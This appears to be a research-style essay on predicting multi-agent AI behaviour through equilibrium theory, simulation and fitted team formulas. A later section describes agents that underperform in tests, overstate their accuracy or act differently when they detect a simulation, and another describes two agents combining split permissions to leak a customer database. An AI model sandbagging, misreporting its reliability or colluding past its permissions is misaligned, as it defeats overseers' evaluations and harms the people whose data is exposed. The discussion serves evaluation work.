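A planner can sometimes narrow down what agents will do without knowing what information they have. Suppose a caller can delegate a job to an agent that is equally likely to be capable or incapable. The caller gains 0.5 if it delegates to a capable agent, loses 1 if it delegates to an incapable one, and gets 0 if it does nothing. The planner doesn't know whether the caller has seen test results, reviews or nothing at all.

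Let *x* be the probability that the caller delegates when the agent is capable, and *y* the probability that it delegates when the agent is incapable. A sensible caller doesn't expect to lose by delegating, so

½ · 0.5*x* − ½ · *y* ≥ 0, or *y* ≤ *x*/2.

The caller delegates (*x* + *y*)/2 of the time, which is at most three quarters of *x*. Since *x* can't exceed 1, the caller delegates at most 75% of the time, whatever it has learned. A caller with no information can't treat capable and incapable agents differently, so *x* equals *y*. The bound then holds only if both are zero, so the caller never delegates.

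| What the caller has | Delegates if capable | Delegates if incapable | Delegates overall | Caller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A test that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Perfect information | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A test that all capable and half of incapable agents pass | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0 |

The last test produces the most delegation, but the caller gains nothing from it on average. A supplier paid by the job would prefer that test. The condition also caps the share of delegated jobs that go to incapable agents at one third.

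The outcomes that pass this kind of check are called *Bayes correlated equilibria*. Each is a joint pattern of abilities, information and actions in which no agent would rather do something else, given its own information and the action the pattern assigns to it. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) credits Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris with the central theorem, that these are exactly the patterns that can arise as Bayesian Nash equilibria when the agents may have extra information. The planner can therefore consider every possible source of information at once by checking a list of inequalities.

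The range narrows if the planner knows some of what the caller knows. Suppose the planner knows that the caller has a test that is right 80% of the time, and may have more information. The caller then delegates between 20% and 65% of the time. The rate can't fall below 20% because, whatever else the caller learns, some of the agents that passed the test would still look good enough to hire.

When there are many callers, the joint pattern of their decisions matters. Suppose ten callers are each deciding whether to hire the same agent, which has a 50% chance of being incapable, and each relies on a test that half of incapable agents pass. If they all use the same test result, all ten hire an incapable agent 25% of the time. If each runs its own independent test, this happens about 0.05% of the time. Each caller delegates equally often in both cases, so a planner that watched only one caller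 couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The planner still needs to know the payoffs and the share of capable agents to calculate these limits. If that share is *p*, the caller can delegate at most 1.5*p* of the time, so the limit disappears once two thirds of agents are capable. The limits also assume that the caller draws sensible conclusions from what it sees. A caller that believed every agent's claims would always delegate and lose 0.25 per job on average. The planner can use the limit as a test, because a caller that delegates more than 75% of the time must be misjudging the odds or have different payoffs from those the planner assumed.

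The range of predictions can also be too wide to be useful. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) narrows it by assuming that the players can observe the outcome and still don't want to change what they did. This assumption could suit a public registry that shows which agents others have hired, but not private deals. In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2025) ask which predictions still hold when the analyst is slightly wrong about the agents' belief hierarchies. They prove that some do in games with a generalised potential function, roughly a single quantity that the players act as if they were jointly trying to raise. To use this result, the planner would have to show that its game has such a function.

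### Measuring payoffs by running the agents

A planner that can run the agents can measure payoffs instead of assuming them. In *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, the planner picks a few strategies for each agent, runs every combination many times, enters the average payoffs in a table, and solves the resulting game. The planner does not need to know what the agents believe, because their beliefs already affect what they do in the runs.

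In a hypothetical example, two suppliers can each instruct their agent to describe its record candidly or to boast. Simulated hiring rounds give the share of rounds in which A earns a fee, and B's results mirror A's:

| | B is candid | B boasts |
|---|---|---|
| A is candid | 50% | 30% |
| A boasts | 56% | 33% |

In the table, A does better by boasting whatever B does, so the prediction is that both will boast, although both would do better if both were candid. But when B boasts, A gains only three percentage points by boasting too. With 100 runs per combination, the standard error of that difference is about 6.6 points, so being candid could easily be A's better choice in that case. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 4,300 runs per combination.

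The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten agents with three strategies each have 59,049 combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, and there are just 66 cases to run. But the private differences in ability that make prediction necessary also mean the agents are not interchangeable, so all 59,049 combinations may have to be run.

The solution covers only the strategies in the table. A supplier might tell its agent to boast to new buyers and be candid with experienced ones, which could beat both of the strategies tested. Analysts therefore search for a strategy that does better against the solution, add it to the table and solve again, but they can never be sure they have found every such strategy. They also need copies of the agents, and a supplier that keeps its agent's tools and instructions secret may not provide a copy that behaves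 like the one it sells.

### Formulas fitted to past teams

It would be cheaper to predict a new team's results from measurements of its members and from how earlier teams did. Kim and colleagues made the most thorough attempt. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, in five arrangements:

- a single agent
- independent agents whose outputs a final step pasted together
- a centralised team with a lead agent that coordinated and checked the others
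- a decentralised team whose members debated until they agreed
- a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised teams

Most combinations of these made 260 configurations in all. They controlled the computing budget so that teams wouldn't win simply by thinking more.

The effect of teamwork depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams scored 63% on financial analysis, against 35% for single agents, because the members could study filings, news and operations separately. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams scored 28%, against 57% for single agents. Averaged across all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

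Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters, covering the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations left out of the fitting. A version with only general ability and the number of tools and agents explained 36%, so the other measures added very little.

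The formula was better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a version based only on ability. But these configurations came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole set of tasks, the formula predicted success rates poorly.

Tests on three newer models are a harder check. They used one of the original sets of tasks, which involves finding information on the web:

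| Arrangement | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The formula gave the same predictions for all three models because they had the same general ability score. Its average error was 7.7 percentage points. In hindsight, guessing 42% every time would have been off by only 4.6 points on average. The formula ranked the hybrid first for every model, but the hybrid was never the best. It ranked the single agent second, but the single agent came last with both Gemini models.

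Kim and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. The new models roughly fit this rule. The best team beat a single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2, which scored 45% alone, and by 14 points with each Gemini model, which scored lower alone. They call the rule their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that. Their best-supported result is that configurations with higher single-agent scores have higher scores overall. The term that measures whether extra agents help less as single-agent scores rise is no longer statistically significant once they allow for having only six sets of tasks (*p* = 0.105).

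A weak agent's position in a team also matters. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models, centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. A team with a weaker Claude model in charge of a stronger one scored 42%, and the reverse arrangement scored 37%. A planner misled about which agent is stronger could therefore assign them the wrong roles.

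### Predicting teamwork from behaviour

General ability may be a poor guide to whether agents cooperate. In the information-sharing experiment described earlier, Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between a model's general ability and its group's results. But they tested only eight models, so the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether models' behaviour in games predicts how well they work in teams. They had 41 open-weight models play six economic games, then had teams of each model analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that put more effort into a coordination game produced more accurate reports, and behaviour in the games predicted results even after controlling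 for other factors, including general ability. The games typically ran 67 times faster than the full task. These are associations among models of at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how well a game would predict the teamwork of a much larger model.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) separates ability from teamwork more directly. A model first does each task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it passes count towards its score. It then works with a scripted teammate that behaves well, and finally does a version of the task with a problem such as a conflict. If its score drops from the second stage to the third, the cause is how it handles the problem rather than a lack of skill.

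### When more than one outcome is stable

Even with perfect measurements, a game can have several equilibria, and theory may not show which one the agents will reach. In one of Kumar and colleagues' games, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the group's lowest effort minus its own. Every common effort level is an equilibrium, because a player that goes higher wastes effort and one that goes lower reduces the minimum. Each player earns 10 if everyone chooses 10, but nothing if everyone chooses 0.

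High effort is risky in a large group. Suppose a player thinks each of the other nine will choose 10 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Choosing 10 then earns 20*p*<sup>9</sup> − 10 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 93%. With a single partner, the threshold is 50%. Groups of people usually drift down to an average effort of 3 or 4, but the models came close to the best outcome 64% of the time. In a game about sharing a common resource, the models did so only 0.5% of the time. An analyst who used human results to predict which equilibrium the models would reach in the effort game would have been wrong.

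Multiple equilibria are less of a problem for the Bayes correlated approach because its range includes all of them, though this may make the range wide. Simulation shows which equilibrium the agents reached, but a different prompt or starting point might lead them to another.

A principal that controls the rewards can sometimes set them so that only one equilibrium remains. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, a human wants two agents to take the same action *θ*, but one prefers to overshoot by 0.3 and the other to undershoot by 0.3. The human knows how the two biases are related, but not the size of either. The human adds rewards that depend only on the gap between the two actions. The gap reveals the biases, and the rewards are designed to cancel them. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which the human can make the remaining errors as small as desired, for example 0.03 instead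 of 0.3. This wouldn't work if the agents' biases were unrelated.

### Agents that behave differently when tested

Most of these predictions use test results, whether as success rates, as the odds of each type or as simulated payoffs. If agents hold back in tests, the error grows when a task has several steps that must all succeed. Suppose an attack on a computer system takes three steps, and each of three agents appears to manage its step 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, the predicted chance of a successful attack is 0.8%. If each agent can really do its step 90% of the time, the actual chance is 73%.

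Agents that overstate their accuracy also make the planner's predictions less reliable. A chain of five agents that each claim to be right 95% of the time should be right 77% of the time, but if each agent's true rate is 75%, the chain will be right only 24% of the time. Agents may also recognise a simulation and cooperate more, or compete less, than they would in real use. The planner can check its predictions against the results of real jobs only after the agents have done them.

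### Abilities that only a group has

A formula based on single-agent results can also miss things that agents can do only together. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, for example, an agent could complete almost nothing without the information that the others held. Permissions can combine in the same way. If agent A can read a customer database but can't send messages, and agent B can send messages but can't read the database, they can leak the data only by working together.

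It is less clear that a team gains new abilities when one agent could have had all the same information and tools. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. Suppose agents pass each other messages *M* based on a full set of information *C*. The messages can't contain more information about the right answer *Y* than *C* does:

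*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information. An ideal agent that could see all of *C* would therefore do at least as well as the team. Real models don't use long texts ideally, which may explain gains like those in financial analysis. And when suppliers keep their tools and records private, no single agent can see all of *C*.

*PACE* (2026) lists reported cases of teams beating single agents, and treats them as untested hypotheses. Some come from a single benchmark, some have no comparison with agents that have the same tools but don't communicate, and others don't give the team and the single agent equal resources. Benchmarks that count only the tasks a model can do alone can't test these hypotheses either, because they exclude the tasks on which a group might show a new ability.

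To find such abilities, the planner has to test agents in combination. Twenty agents make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the planner would have to choose which combinations to test, perhaps starting with agents whose tools and permissions complement each other.
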